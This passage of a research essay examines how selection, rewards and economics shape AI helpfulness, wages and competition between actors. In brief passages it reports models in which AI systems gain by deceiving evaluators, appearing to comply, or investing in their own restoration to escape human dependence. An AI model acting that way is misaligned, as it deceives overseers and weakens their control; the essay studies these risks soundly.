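Insurance alone favours little help when shocks are rare. Rewards can favour more help because people can pay them in every normal round. If the expected reward, rB, is at least the cost of helping, c, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps. With a targeting accuracy of 0.9, r is 0.8, so the reward, B, must be at least 12.5% of a copy's earnings.

The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, except that r represents people's ability to recognise which systems helped them, rather than relatedness. This ability replaces the kinship that Hendrycks found missing between people and AI.

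Once rewards make up for the resources that helping uses, the favoured share stays at 100% however well the lineage can restore itself, because helpful copies do at least as well as the others in every kind of round. Rewarding good behaviour all the time is therefore more robust than rescuing helpful systems after a disaster. But the reward has to grow in proportion to what a copy could earn without it. If AI systems become ten times richer and helping still takes a tenth of their resources, people will have to provide ten times the reward.

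### Benefits that every lineage shares

If people restore and reward copies regardless of which ones helped them, the favoured share is zero, however valuable the help is. An AI system that prevents an epidemic may leave more people alive to build data centres and buy AI services. But its rivals can use those data centres and sell to those customers too, without having spent resources on preventing the epidemic, so the benefit gives its lineage no advantage over them.

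One way around this is to tie each AI system's success to that of particular people. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with red and green bacteria that shows how an outside rule can make two competitors depend on each other for success. Researchers put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose which mixtures to keep at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to half red and half green, both colours survived.

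Rainey thinks societies could do something similar with people and AI. If everyone had to carry an AI device, and children's devices received copies of their parents' algorithms, an algorithm that helped its owners raise more children would be copied to more devices. He expects this would make people and AI more dependent on each other, and worries that somebody could use the arrangement maliciously. The arrangement would also select for the number of children people raise, which is a poor measure of how well they live, and each round of selection would take a human generation.

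### How the incentive can disappear

An AI lineage may become less dependent on people by putting resources into its own recovery, for example through backups or spare hardware. Suppose targeting accuracy is 0.9 and each copy people restore leaves one successor. A lineage then gains r·hH/c = 8 units of restoration for each unit of resources it uses to help people. Selection favours helping people if a unit used for self-restoration yields 7, but if it yields 9, selection favours a lineage that puts nothing into helping people and uses those resources to protect itself. The model switches abruptly between these outcomes, so people might see little change in behaviour before the incentive to help them vanished.

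The incentive can also weaken without any technical progress, because people's capacity to restore AI systems may be limited. Suppose a lineage's ability to restore itself starts at 1% of what people provide per copy, so the favoured share is 6.5%. If the number of copies grows sevenfold and people's total capacity stays the same, the ratio rises to 7% and the favoured share falls to zero. This applies to repairs that use up scarce labour or hardware. A software patch can restore any number of copies, and Lo and Zhao assume elsewhere in the paper that restoration works this way.

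People may also neglect their part, because finding out which systems were helpful takes effort. Lo and Zhao model two types of people, those who make the effort to target accurately and those who restore systems at random. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, the careless people get the same benefit without the effort, and the careful ones gradually disappear. With the example's shocks and costs and no self-restoration, about 71% of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any help at all.

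If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, careful targeting can sustain itself once enough people take part, but it may die out if too few do at the start. A government could avoid this problem by making every buyer help pay for evaluation. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), which models people, AI systems and institutions as a dynamical system, also concludes that reciprocity strengthens coexistence and governance stabilises it.

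People could penalise systems as well as reward them, but evaluation is imperfect, so penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. Good behaviour that depends on controls may also fade when the controls end. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which helping people puts a system at a 5% disadvantage in each round of AI development, shocks are rare, people no longer distinguish between systems, and 50 rounds fit into a human generation. Over that time, the ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value.

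Controlling AI also requires people who can manage without it. In Lo and Zhao's appendix on this problem, the share of independent people that selection favours equals the chance of an AI failure in a human generation divided by the fraction of reproductive success a person loses by staying independent. If that chance is 3% and the loss is 30%, the share is 10%. More reliable AI would therefore leave fewer people able to do without it.

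### How much help people would need

Selection might favour AI systems that give people some help and still leave people worse off. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow without AI, that aligned activity adds to this growth and that self-directed activity reduces it. Both effects strengthen as the number of AI systems per person rises. If they can strengthen without limit, people need the aligned share of AI activity to be above β₋/(β₊ + β₋), where β₊ is the benefit from a unit of aligned activity and β₋ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. This threshold is one half when the benefit and harm are equal.

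In the earlier example with a targeting accuracy of 0.9, suppose the lineage's ability to restore itself is 5% of people's. The favoured share is then 1.6%, so a unit of help would have to do people about 60 times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity did harm. If it did less, and AI could outgrow people without their support, the human population would eventually fall towards zero. An AI population that cannot restore itself could not cause this, because as people became fewer, they would restore fewer copies, the next shocks would shrink the AI population, and its harm to people would decline.

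Chance can decide the outcome when both populations are growing. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the aligned share started below the 32% that people needed, but it rose as a growing human population became able to restore more copies. Five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI enough for people to reach the threshold. In another run with the same starting conditions but only one shock, AI grew too quickly and the human population collapsed. People reached the threshold within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

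Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of assumptions, with no rewards and no self-restoration. Selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. Together, more frequent shocks, better targeting, help that burdened the AI systems less and a lower required share raised the figure to 99.7%, even without rewards. These percentages are not probabilities of human survival, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges without data to support them.

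### Doubts about the assumptions

The insurance works because copies of the same system behave differently, so some are helpful when a shock comes. But copies of one model tend to act alike. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours either full alignment or none if all the copies in a lineage take the same action in each round. In the example without rewards or self-restoration, selection would then favour help only if people's targeting were at least about 99.4% accurate. At 90% accuracy, the favoured share would be zero instead of 7.8%. The original result would still hold if each copy divided its own effort and people restored it in proportion to how much it had helped.

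The prediction of human decline depends on the assumption that self-directed activity harms people. A copy that works only for its own growth still has to earn money, and it may do so by selling people something they want. If such activity did people no net harm, the human population in this model would keep growing even if no copy took the aligned action. Lo and Zhao concede that they specify these effects directly instead of deriving them from an economic model of production and consumption. Their results can show what would follow from a given amount of harm, but not whether competition would cause that harm.

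The model also treats people as a single population that rewards whatever helps it. In practice, the company that owns an AI system usually decides whether to restore it, and that company has an interest in its own profits. If it can accurately tell which copies made it money, selection will favour those copies, including any that did so by harming others. Even when the public has some influence, people may rescue what they like instead of what helps them. The users who got GPT-4o restored, for example, wanted it partly for its warmth. Targeting accuracy therefore protects people in general only if those who decide what to restore are looking for benefits to people in general.

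Selection through occasional rescue may also be too slow to matter. In the example with a targeting accuracy of 0.9 and no rewards or self-restoration, a lineage at the favoured share of 7.8% has a rival that never helps. After 50 rounds, the helpful lineage's size relative to its rival is about 11% larger than at the start if there was one shock, and about 32% smaller if there was none. If it starts at a hundredth of its rival's size, it needs at least 2,300 rounds on average to catch up, which is more than 500 years at three months a round.

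Lo and Zhao acknowledge that adjustment can take many human generations. In three of their simulated cases, the median time for AI systems to approach the favoured share ranged from 600 to 2,200 rounds. Developers redesign their models far more quickly, so for the foreseeable future their choices will probably influence how helpful AI is much more than this form of insurance will. Large, regular rewards could act faster, both by changing which lineages grow and by giving developers a reason to build helpful systems.

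### Systems that learn or design their successors

AI systems can also adapt within a lineage. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that counts the rewards it receives for the task and for good conduct, then chooses each in proportion. With enough experience, its behaviour comes to match those rewards, a process they call socialisation when people supply the rewards. Later training can undo it. An agent that has counted 90 rewards for conduct and 10 for the task reaches an even split after 80 more rewards for the task, while one that has counted 900 and 100 needs 800 more. Long experience of good incentives offers some protection, although violations become more common well before the split is even, and an agent that forgets old experience has less protection.

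Brennan and colleagues stress that such an agent becomes aligned only if its environment rewards appropriate behaviour. It can learn harmful behaviour just as effectively in a badly designed environment. They also consider rules that no experience can change. A fixed prohibition makes sense when a single violation could be disastrous, but it can do harm if it turns out to be wrong.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) studies AI systems that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, which determines the system's fitness, but they do not control what the system designs. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so a lineage could not reliably pass down a fixed tendency to help people, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model it does.

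In Harris's model, even fitness need not increase. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, people have no better program to choose. To guarantee improvement, he assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Fitness then concentrates at the highest level the programs can reach.

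Whether selection favours AI systems that benefit people depends on what evaluators reward. Harris finds that if deceiving evaluators adds to the resources a system receives, selection favours both capability and deception. For instance, if evaluators in effect give a point for each unit of either, a system with 8 units of capability and 3 of deception scores 11 and beats an honest system with 9 units of capability. Even if selection maximises fitness, disaster remains possible when fitness predicts benefit to people imperfectly and the harm a system can do is unlimited.

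Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this could raise targeting accuracy, but only if the task measures help to people. For example, a system cannot use flattery to pass a test of factoring large numbers, but passing does not show that it will benefit anyone. Objective tests would be more useful where they can measure the benefit itself, as when a clinical trial tests whether a drug designed by the system cures patients.

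## Would more efficient AI leave people unable to support themselves?

An AI system that honestly designs a useful drug may still put chemists out of work. If AI could do every job with fewer resources than people need to stay alive, people might be unable to earn a living, even if no system had deceived anyone or escaped control. Economists disagree about how likely this is. Much depends on which resource first limits AI and whether people need it too.

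### Why a worse worker can keep a job

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith used this principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at every task.

In his example, a unit of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor does $200 worth of medical work in the hour. Suppose she could do only $20 worth of engineering, a figure Smith does not give. There are two ways to divide the work:

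| | AI produces | Doctor produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does engineering, doctor does medicine | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |
| AI does medicine, doctor does engineering | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |

For each dollar of medical work, the AI gives up $2 of engineering and the doctor gives up 10 cents. So she has the comparative advantage in medicine, even though the AI is five times better at it.

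The argument works because computing power is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another. Smith doesn't think cheaper computing would change this. He argues that as AI makes society richer, demand for the most valuable AI work will rise, and so will the cost of using AI for anything else. In a society that rich, people might happily pay $300 for a haircut.

### Gains from trade and a living wage

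The example shows that the doctor should treat patients, but not how much she will earn. Suppose the AI's $1,000 comes from providing five times as much of the same service as she provides in an hour, so that a fifth of a unit of computing power can replace an hour of her work. If a unit rents for $2,000, replacing her costs $400, so she can still earn $200. If companies install so many chips that a unit rents for $500, replacing her costs $100, and no hospital will pay her more than that. At $50 a unit, she can charge at most $10. Her comparative advantage is the same in all three cases because it depends on what she and the AI can do, not on the rent.

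Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that comparative advantage is consistent with wages too low to buy food, since anyone can find a job if they will work for almost nothing. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. Smith's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that AI's opportunity cost will keep rising, and that claim needs a reason beyond comparative advantage.

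The doctor's case is an instance of a general limit. Suppose AI needs k units of a scarce resource, such as energy, to do what a person does in an hour, and each unit costs ρ. An employer can buy the work from an AI company for about ρk, so the hourly wage, w, cannot stay above that. If a person needs m units of the same resource for each hour worked, staying alive costs ρm. The wage covers this only if:

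ρm ≤ w ≤ ρk, which requires m ≤ k

The price of a resource such as energy doesn't affect whether the maximum wage workers can charge would cover their living costs. If energy becomes ten times as expensive, AI costs ten times as much to run and workers can charge up to ten times as much, but their living costs also rise tenfold. People can live on their wages only if AI needs at least as much of the resource as they do. Even then they might not earn enough, because their actual wages could be below that maximum.

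The relevant value of k is the one for the best-paid work a person can still do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* compares the median wage with the price of electricity and finds that a smartphone is about 5,000 times cheaper than a person for a minute of multiplication. Nobody can earn a living doing sums by hand any more, but people who once did could move to work that machines were bad at. More efficient AI threatens people's ability to support themselves only when no such work is left.

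### How much energy a worker needs

A diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day supplies an average of about 116 watts. People who work 40 hours a week also need food for the other 128, so they need about 0.49 kilowatt-hours of food for each hour worked, not counting housing, heating or children.

The comparison is worse for people if the scarce resource is land, because crops capture far less sunlight than solar panels. Suppose a field stores 0.5% of its sunlight as food and a panel turns 20% into electricity. Covered with panels, the land that feeds the worker could then supply 19.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each hour worked. An AI system that did the same work with less electricity would use the land more efficiently.

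How AI compares depends heavily on the task. Google reported in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, so 19.5 kilowatt-hours would cover about 81,000 prompts. But an agent may run for hours and call a model thousands of times. Suppose a 10-kilowatt server takes two hours to do an hour of human work. If it does only that job, it uses 20 kilowatt-hours, slightly more than the worker's land could supply. If it handles 100 jobs like this at once, each uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours, less than the energy in the worker's food.

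Barnett expects AI to eventually need less energy than people do for the same work. People get tired, and their memory and concentration did not evolve for modern work. An AI without these limitations could do more work with each unit of energy, even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

### When the limit is less severe

The calculation assumes that people and AI compete for one resource. Smith's argument can still hold if AI also needs something that people do not, such as chips. Suppose energy costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and a person needs 20 kilowatt-hours for each hour worked while AI needs only 2 to do the same work. The person's energy costs $2 and the AI's costs 20 cents. If the AI's chips add at least $1.80 to the cost of the job, the person can still charge enough to live.

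Smith thinks chips may remain a separate constraint. He cites Rock's law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and notes that energy prices have changed much less. But Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect chips to be a bottleneck mainly in the short term, because people and machines can build more factories. They think minerals, or ultimately energy and matter, could be scarce for much longer.

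Smith accepted in his original essay that competition for energy could impoverish people. When he reposted it in 2026, he put more weight on this, warning of the danger that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy". He favours some legal limit on data centres. The wage formula shows how such a limit could help. If AI companies had to pay five times as much for energy as households did, replacing people would cost employers more, but people's living costs would not rise. Wages could then cover subsistence as long as AI needed at least a fifth as much energy as a person.

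The limit also assumes that AI can replace a worker completely. Philip Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* considers a less extreme case, in which output can grow without any workers but machines still make workers more productive. Suppose K units of capital and L workers produce K + 2√(KL) units of output. If there is one worker and capital grows from 1 unit to 100, the wage rises from 1 to 10, while labour's share of output falls from 33% to 8%.

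Finally, some customers may prefer to be served by a person. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, suggests that this could become a mark of status. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as judge and priest, that society might reserve for people. If labour's share of income fell from 25% to no less than 5%, and the economy grew a hundredfold, total wages would be at least 20 times their original level.

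Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that a human touch will protect every job of this kind. He imagines an AI that could diagnose sick children far better than any doctor, and asks whether anyone would keep them from it because it wasn't human. In their reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give a better counterexample, sport, where audiences pay partly for the human effort. But sport employs few people, and human services can support a whole population only if the people who own AI spend enough on them.

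### Would wages collapse?

Most of these economists expect labour's share of income to shrink if machines can do all the work, but they disagree about whether wages would fall.

In Hanson's model, computers at first do a few jobs and make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Once it pays to build machines that can replace people, wages must match the cost of a machine doing the same work, so they fall with the price of computers. Hanson assumes this price halves every two years, while the economy doubles every 18 months. At those rates, wages would fall to about 3% of their starting level in ten years, and output would grow about a hundredfold. People who lived on wages could be ruined even as investors grew richer.

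Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which reduces the number of tasks that need people, and investment, which gives people more equipment to work with. Wages can rise indefinitely if some tasks always remain too difficult for machines and investment keeps up. But if machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the last task is automated. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh's figures imply that the wage falls to about a third of its starting level and stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year.

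Restrepo is more optimistic. He assumes that AI will be able to do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, but that people may still do some of it because the computing power has better uses. Their wages then settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. In Hanson's model, wages keep falling because machines keep getting cheaper. In Restrepo's, wages level off because he assumes that the amount of computing power needed for a task stops falling, and the price of computing power settles too.

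Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. Otherwise, some could withdraw to a zone without AI, produce as they used to and be better off. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if they need land or energy that the AI economy can outbid them for. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals as another possible bottleneck. They also object that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from some. An office worker could end up earning more than her grandmother did but less than she herself earned last year.

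A fixed resource also makes a large difference in Korinek and Suh's model. In their most familiar scenario, some tasks always remain for people, and wages rise forever. If a tenth of output goes to the owners of a resource that nobody can produce more of, wages instead peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

Barnett's case rests mainly on fixed resources. Suppose the number of workers, counting AI systems, and the amount of capital both grow tenfold, while land stays fixed and receives a fifth of output. Wages then fall by 37% unless better technology raises productivity by 58%. He thinks technology may well improve fast enough to prevent this fall for many years, because AI can do research too. But progress cannot continue at a constant rate forever. Even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms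 in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. These are personal estimates, and the argument from physical limits supports the hundred-year estimate much better than the 20-year one.

If land or energy becomes scarce, part of the income that workers lose goes to the owners of those resources. Restrepo points out that the combined total of wages and returns to such resources would still rise, even excluding income from computing power. He adds that people own these resources just as they own their labour. That is true of people as a whole, but many individuals own very little land or energy.

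### What happened to horses

Writers who expect AI to impoverish people often compare humans to horses. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their numbers fell sharply. According to Smith, the main problem was that horses took up urban land for stables and human time for their care, and people had more profitable uses for both. Smith considers food a lesser problem, since calories were getting cheaper.

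The comparison with horses shows that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living, because a horse could do useful work and still be worth less than it cost to keep. It also shows that the resource that decides the outcome may be one few people are watching, as stable space was.

What happened to horses when cars replaced them is a poor guide to what would happen to people, because horses owned nothing and could not vote. When cars made city land more valuable, the gain went to the owners of the stables. A horse's owner also decided whether it would breed. People can protect themselves from falling demand for their labour by owning the machines that replace them and by electing governments that tax the machines' owners.

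### Living without a wage

The price of a scarce resource also cancels out for people who own enough of it. Suppose a person needs M units of energy a day and owns land that yields E units a day. If energy costs ρ per unit, the person's income is ρE and their cost of living is ρM, so they can live without working whenever E is at least M, however expensive energy becomes. Someone who owns half of what they need has to earn only the other half. Cheap, efficient AI therefore threatens the lives of people who lack both a sufficient wage and a sufficient claim on resources.

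In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. They have a commercial interest in automation, but Hanson's model supports the basic point, since income per person in the model can rise quickly if people keep a constant share of capital.

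At present, that share is very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% owned no stocks. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be far more valuable if solar panels and robot factories spread. But a house would still give its owners shelter, which would reduce what they had to buy.

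Trammell and Patel also expect ownership to become more concentrated. In the past, when the rich accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines and wages rose, which limited inequality. This stops if machines can replace workers. Wealthy people also tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. They conclude that only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous.

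Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes this argument and separates the claim that labour's share will fall to zero from the claim that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. Both claims are also separate from the question of whether people would have enough to live on, since in a rich enough society the poorest could live comfortably while a few people owned nearly everything.

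Supporting people could even become easier. Suppose it would take 10% of today's output to support everyone who has no capital. If output grows a hundredfold and necessities stay the same price, a tax of 0.1% would be enough. If competition for land makes necessities 50 times more expensive, the tax would need to be 5%, which is well within the range that governments collect now.

### Losing the claim as well as the wage

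Efficient AI would leave people destitute only if they also lacked property, or lost it, and received too little from governments or charity. Smith doubts that governments would let this happen. They could tax the owners of AI or limit the resources it uses, and he thinks it unlikely that a few owners with robot armies would overthrow governments and let most people starve.

People would also have time to prepare if wages fell gradually. They could vote for a share of AI's income while the economy still depended on their work. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns, which would give people an income that did not depend on finding a job. AI's owners might have reason to leave other people's property alone, since their own fortunes also depend on courts that enforce ownership.

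There are serious arguments on the other side. Thompson and colleagues warn that AI companies' shareholders could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states may neglect citizens whose labour and taxes they no longer need. If both happened, the people most dependent on transfers would have the least influence over whether those payments continued. Barnett, who is broadly optimistic about human welfare, does not rule out expropriation or violent revolution. Smith worries that AI systems may come to own themselves, in which case their profits would no longer go to people.

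Smith's own historical examples give reason to doubt his confidence in governments. Farms use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. In late nineteenth-century India, growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. India was under British rule, and the victims could not vote the government out. Markets sent local resources to richer people far away, and the authorities did not prevent the deaths.

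That precedent is most worrying for people in countries that own little AI. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries have been able to catch up because foreign equipment and methods make their plentiful, underused labour productive. If machines can replace that labour, poor countries can no longer catch up this way. A worker there may lose the chance of a better wage to AI systems owned abroad, yet have no vote in the country that can tax those systems. Even a generous welfare state in the United States would not protect her unless it paid foreigners too.

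People could also lose their property without a coup or a change in the law. Someone who owned barely enough to live on might have to sell some of it to pay for an illness or a bad investment. If such losses took 2% of the holding each year, half would be gone in 34 years. Shares that people could not sell or borrow against would prevent this, but would also stop them from moving the money into something better.

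More efficient AI could therefore leave people unable to support themselves, but only if governments cannot or will not tax AI's owners, or if the people affected have no claim on any government that can. The danger is greater if wages fall before another source of income is in place, because workers would by then have lost much of their bargaining power.

### Signs in energy, prices and pay

Data centres do not yet use enough electricity to threaten people's subsistence. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030, just under 3%. These totals include data centres that have nothing to do with AI. If the share kept doubling every six years, data centres would not use half of the world's electricity until the 2050s. They could still raise electricity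 bills much sooner in places that have many of them.

The cost of AI is harder to interpret, because the price of a token can fall while the cost of a finished task rises. If a token becomes 90% cheaper but an agent uses 50 times as many to do a task more thoroughly, the task costs five times as much. An employer deciding whether to replace someone needs to know the full cost of the work, including checking it and correcting mistakes.

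Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, and more efficient hardware contributed another factor of 45. But in 2025 they thought many tasks would still cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate covers only computer vision, and AI systems that need less adaptation to each workplace could become competitive sooner.

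Pay has risen despite past automation. Smith reports that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by 2030 total output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower, while pay in other occupations grows faster than it otherwise would. The lower pay would be a serious loss for many office workers, though most could still afford food and housing. But the scenarios end in 2030, and Barnett expects the pressure on wages to be greatest long after that, once technological progress can no longer make up for the scarcity of land and energy.

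## Can well-meaning actors compete without giving up their values?

People who own enough to live on could still lose their influence over the future if other people's wealth grows faster. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner intended and most owners meant well. A few owners might reinvest everything they earned while the others spent part of their income on things they valued. Over centuries, selection could leave most of the world's resources with the owners who cared only about growth.

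### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano offered a reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that people with aligned AI and similar resources can copy whatever an AI system with bad aims does to gain influence. If it builds factories or invests in research, so can they. The influence they gain must also be flexible enough to use for any purpose later, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

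The argument relies on symmetry. If AI systems with bad aims controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled the other 99%, people could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and manage each part just as the AI systems managed theirs. None of the 100 parts would have an advantage over the others, so people could expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

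Real competition is less symmetrical, and Christiano discusses several ways the assumption could fail. If alignment is too difficult, people can't use AI to copy what a hostile AI does. An AI system could also threaten to kill people, who might be unable to make an equivalent threat against software. People may care less about the distant future than AI systems do, and spend resources that the systems would invest. Christiano thinks this might give the AI systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument. In the comments on his post, he added that people might hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

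One critic in that discussion argued that an obedient AI would go along with its owner's mistakes, and so do worse than an AI pursuing its own aims. Christiano answered that he had in mind wishes such as gaining flexible influence and staying in control of it, not narrow instructions such as starting a car company. To serve such wishes, an AI would have to work out what its owner would want after reflection, and that kind of AI is harder to build than one that follows orders.

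Symmetry can also fail when the competitors might ruin each other. Another online critic illustrated this with a short game between two players, here called the moderate and the zealot. The moderate values her own victory at 3, the zealot's at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. The zealot values his own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. The moderate moves first and can surrender, wait or attack. An attack has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If she waits, the zealot has the same choices, and if he also waits, each has an even chance of winning.

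The zealot would attack, because attacking is worth 1.8 to him and waiting is worth 1.5. The moderate therefore expects 1.2 if she waits, 1.8 if she attacks and 2 if she surrenders, so she surrenders. If she hated the prospect of his victory as much as he hates the prospect of hers, she would attack. Willingness to let the other side win makes everyone safer here, as it did in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but here it also gives the less scrupulous player control of the future.

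### A small difference in growth

If an actor and its rivals all grow at 10% a year, its share of total wealth never changes. If it grows at 9% because it spends the difference on something it values, its wealth relative to its rivals' falls after a century to (1.09/1.10)¹⁰⁰, or about 40%, of what it was. An actor that began with half the world's wealth would then have 29%, and would have about 1% after 500 years.

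The actor's falling share would be relative disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense, not poverty, because the actor would be about 5,500 times richer after the first century than at the start. If owners could keep what they held, its share would stop falling once growth reached its physical limits.

A one-time or temporary loss does much less damage. If an actor gives away a fifth of its wealth and then grows as fast as its rivals, its relative size stays at 80% of the starting level. If it grows at 9% for ten years while its rivals grow at 10%, and then matches them, it keeps 91%. Good values are therefore a serious disadvantage only if they keep slowing an actor's growth for as long as the competition lasts.

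### The problems alignment would leave

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a public talk in San Francisco on the question "Can goodness compete?" He separated several problems that people often confuse and argued that some are much easier to solve than others.

Carlsmith expects people will be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work in the long run. But human values could still be realized if AI worked to promote them. When a parent hires a security guard to protect her children, the guard does the work, but the work serves the parent's values and the children benefit. Similarly, an AI could earn money or defend property for people who couldn't do either as well themselves.

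To compete without giving up their values, people must be able to direct AI towards what they value. If doing so made the AI slower or more expensive than its rivals, good values would be at a disadvantage. Successful technical alignment would remove that disadvantage, but not those that come from the values themselves. For example, a perfectly aligned AI whose owner forbids it to lie may still lose a contract to one whose owner allows it.

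Competition can also leave everyone worse off, as in the models of AI races. Civilisations racing to colonise space, for example, might burn most of what they found there to get ahead. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such outcomes, because every participant would gain from an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to reach.

He thinks the hardest problem would come from actors that value only growth and consumption, which he compares to locusts. Such an actor might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would object, because it needs the galaxy's material, and it might agree to a slower race. A locust has no reason to agree, because it does not regard the waste as a loss.

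Carlsmith lists other disadvantages that good values might have. Well-meaning actors may refuse to steal or to use strategies that cause suffering. They may have to protect human bodies, which are fragile, and take time to consider whether they are making a moral mistake. Some bad values may also be easier to spread by persuasion.

Carlsmith acknowledges that he can choose the rival that makes his case look strongest. It would be very surprising if no possible values had any advantage over good ones, but the most dangerous ones may never arise. A strategy that wins in one environment may also fail in another, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Still, he sees some pressure towards locust-like values even if nobody creates them on purpose, because an actor that begins to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that wants it for some other purpose.

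An audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, because companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets give more weight to the preferences of those with more money, so if selection moved most of the wealth to locusts, an efficient market would mainly serve them.

Carlsmith is less sure how bad a world of locusts would be. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. Their world might also contain many changing strategies rather than endless copies of one. But nobody understands consciousness well enough to rely on locusts having it, and he considers a terrible outcome plausible enough to justify some limits on competition.

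### Competing now and acting later

Carl Shulman described a similar contest in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). Two neighbouring civilisations begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to compete almost equally well, because they can also expand at close to the maximum speed and build their happy societies after they have secured the territory.

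He also points out that the loss may be partial. If the two civilisations divided the universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had everything. Half a universe of happy lives would still be an enormous amount of good, although suffering in the Locusts' half might offset some of it.

The limit on travel speed helps the Eudaimonians too. A civilisation that spreads outwards at a constant speed reaches a volume proportional to the cube of that speed. If the Eudaimonians are 1% slower, they reach about 97% as much space in the same time, provided each side expands into its own empty region. By contrast, in the example of wealth that grows by 9% or 10% a year, the slower actor fell to 40% of its initial relative size because the difference compounded every year.

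The Eudaimonians also have to keep the territory they reach. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and inferred that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter argued that because space is so vast, whoever arrives first can devote a few resources to defence and force an attacker to use vastly more. These figures are guesses, and the argument would be weaker if a rival could destroy a region without capturing it.

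Patience is also risky. A patient actor may have to wait thousands of years to pursue what it values while its AI systems design generations of successors, and the last of these must still share its values. An actor that doesn't care what its successors value can adopt new designs without checking them. If checking lowers the patient actor's annual growth by one percentage point, it falls to 40% of its initial relative size in a century, just like the actor that spent the money on its values. If it skips the checks and loses 1% of its holdings each year to systems with different aims, it keeps only 37% after a century.

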